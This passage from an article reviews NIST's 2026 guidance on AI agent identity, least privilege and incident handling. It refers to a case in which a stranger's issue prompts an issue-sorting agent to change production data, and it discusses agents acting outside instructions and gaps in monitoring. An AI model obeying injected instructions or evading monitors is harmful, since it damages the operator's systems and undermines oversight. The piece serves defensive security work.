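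NIST's *Back to the Future*, from August, comes closer to covering what belongs in a secrets table. It warns about shared credentials, long-lived keys in configuration files and logs, broad permissions, agents that run under a user's own account, and people who approve requests by reflex. An auditor could use it as a checklist, but it doesn't explain how to find these problems in code.

In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out the principles for the project. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten principles drew on more than 600 responses to the February paper. Each agent should have its own identity, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record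 of its actions. The repaired issue-sorting agent meets the separation principle because its dispatch code doesn't use the model's reasons. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet every tenet, and a practice guide with worked examples is still to come.

More detailed controls may come from NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which adapts the agency's general security catalogue to AI. (A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) NIST plans separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, but by late October the only parts it had published were a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI.

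NIST, the NSA and the US cyber agency CISA also published ten practices for handling incidents in October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. They include least privilege, strict network allowlists and severity scoring. But according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their definition of a control incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If a stranger's issue led the issue-sorting agent to change production data, that would count only as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A team that adopts these practices should make sure its own reporting rules cover both kinds of incident.

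TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, points out another gap in the practices, which recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host and the network, but not identities, OAuth grants or API tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this, but the criticism applies to the attack through the nightly job, because monitoring the agent's own machine would miss the last part.
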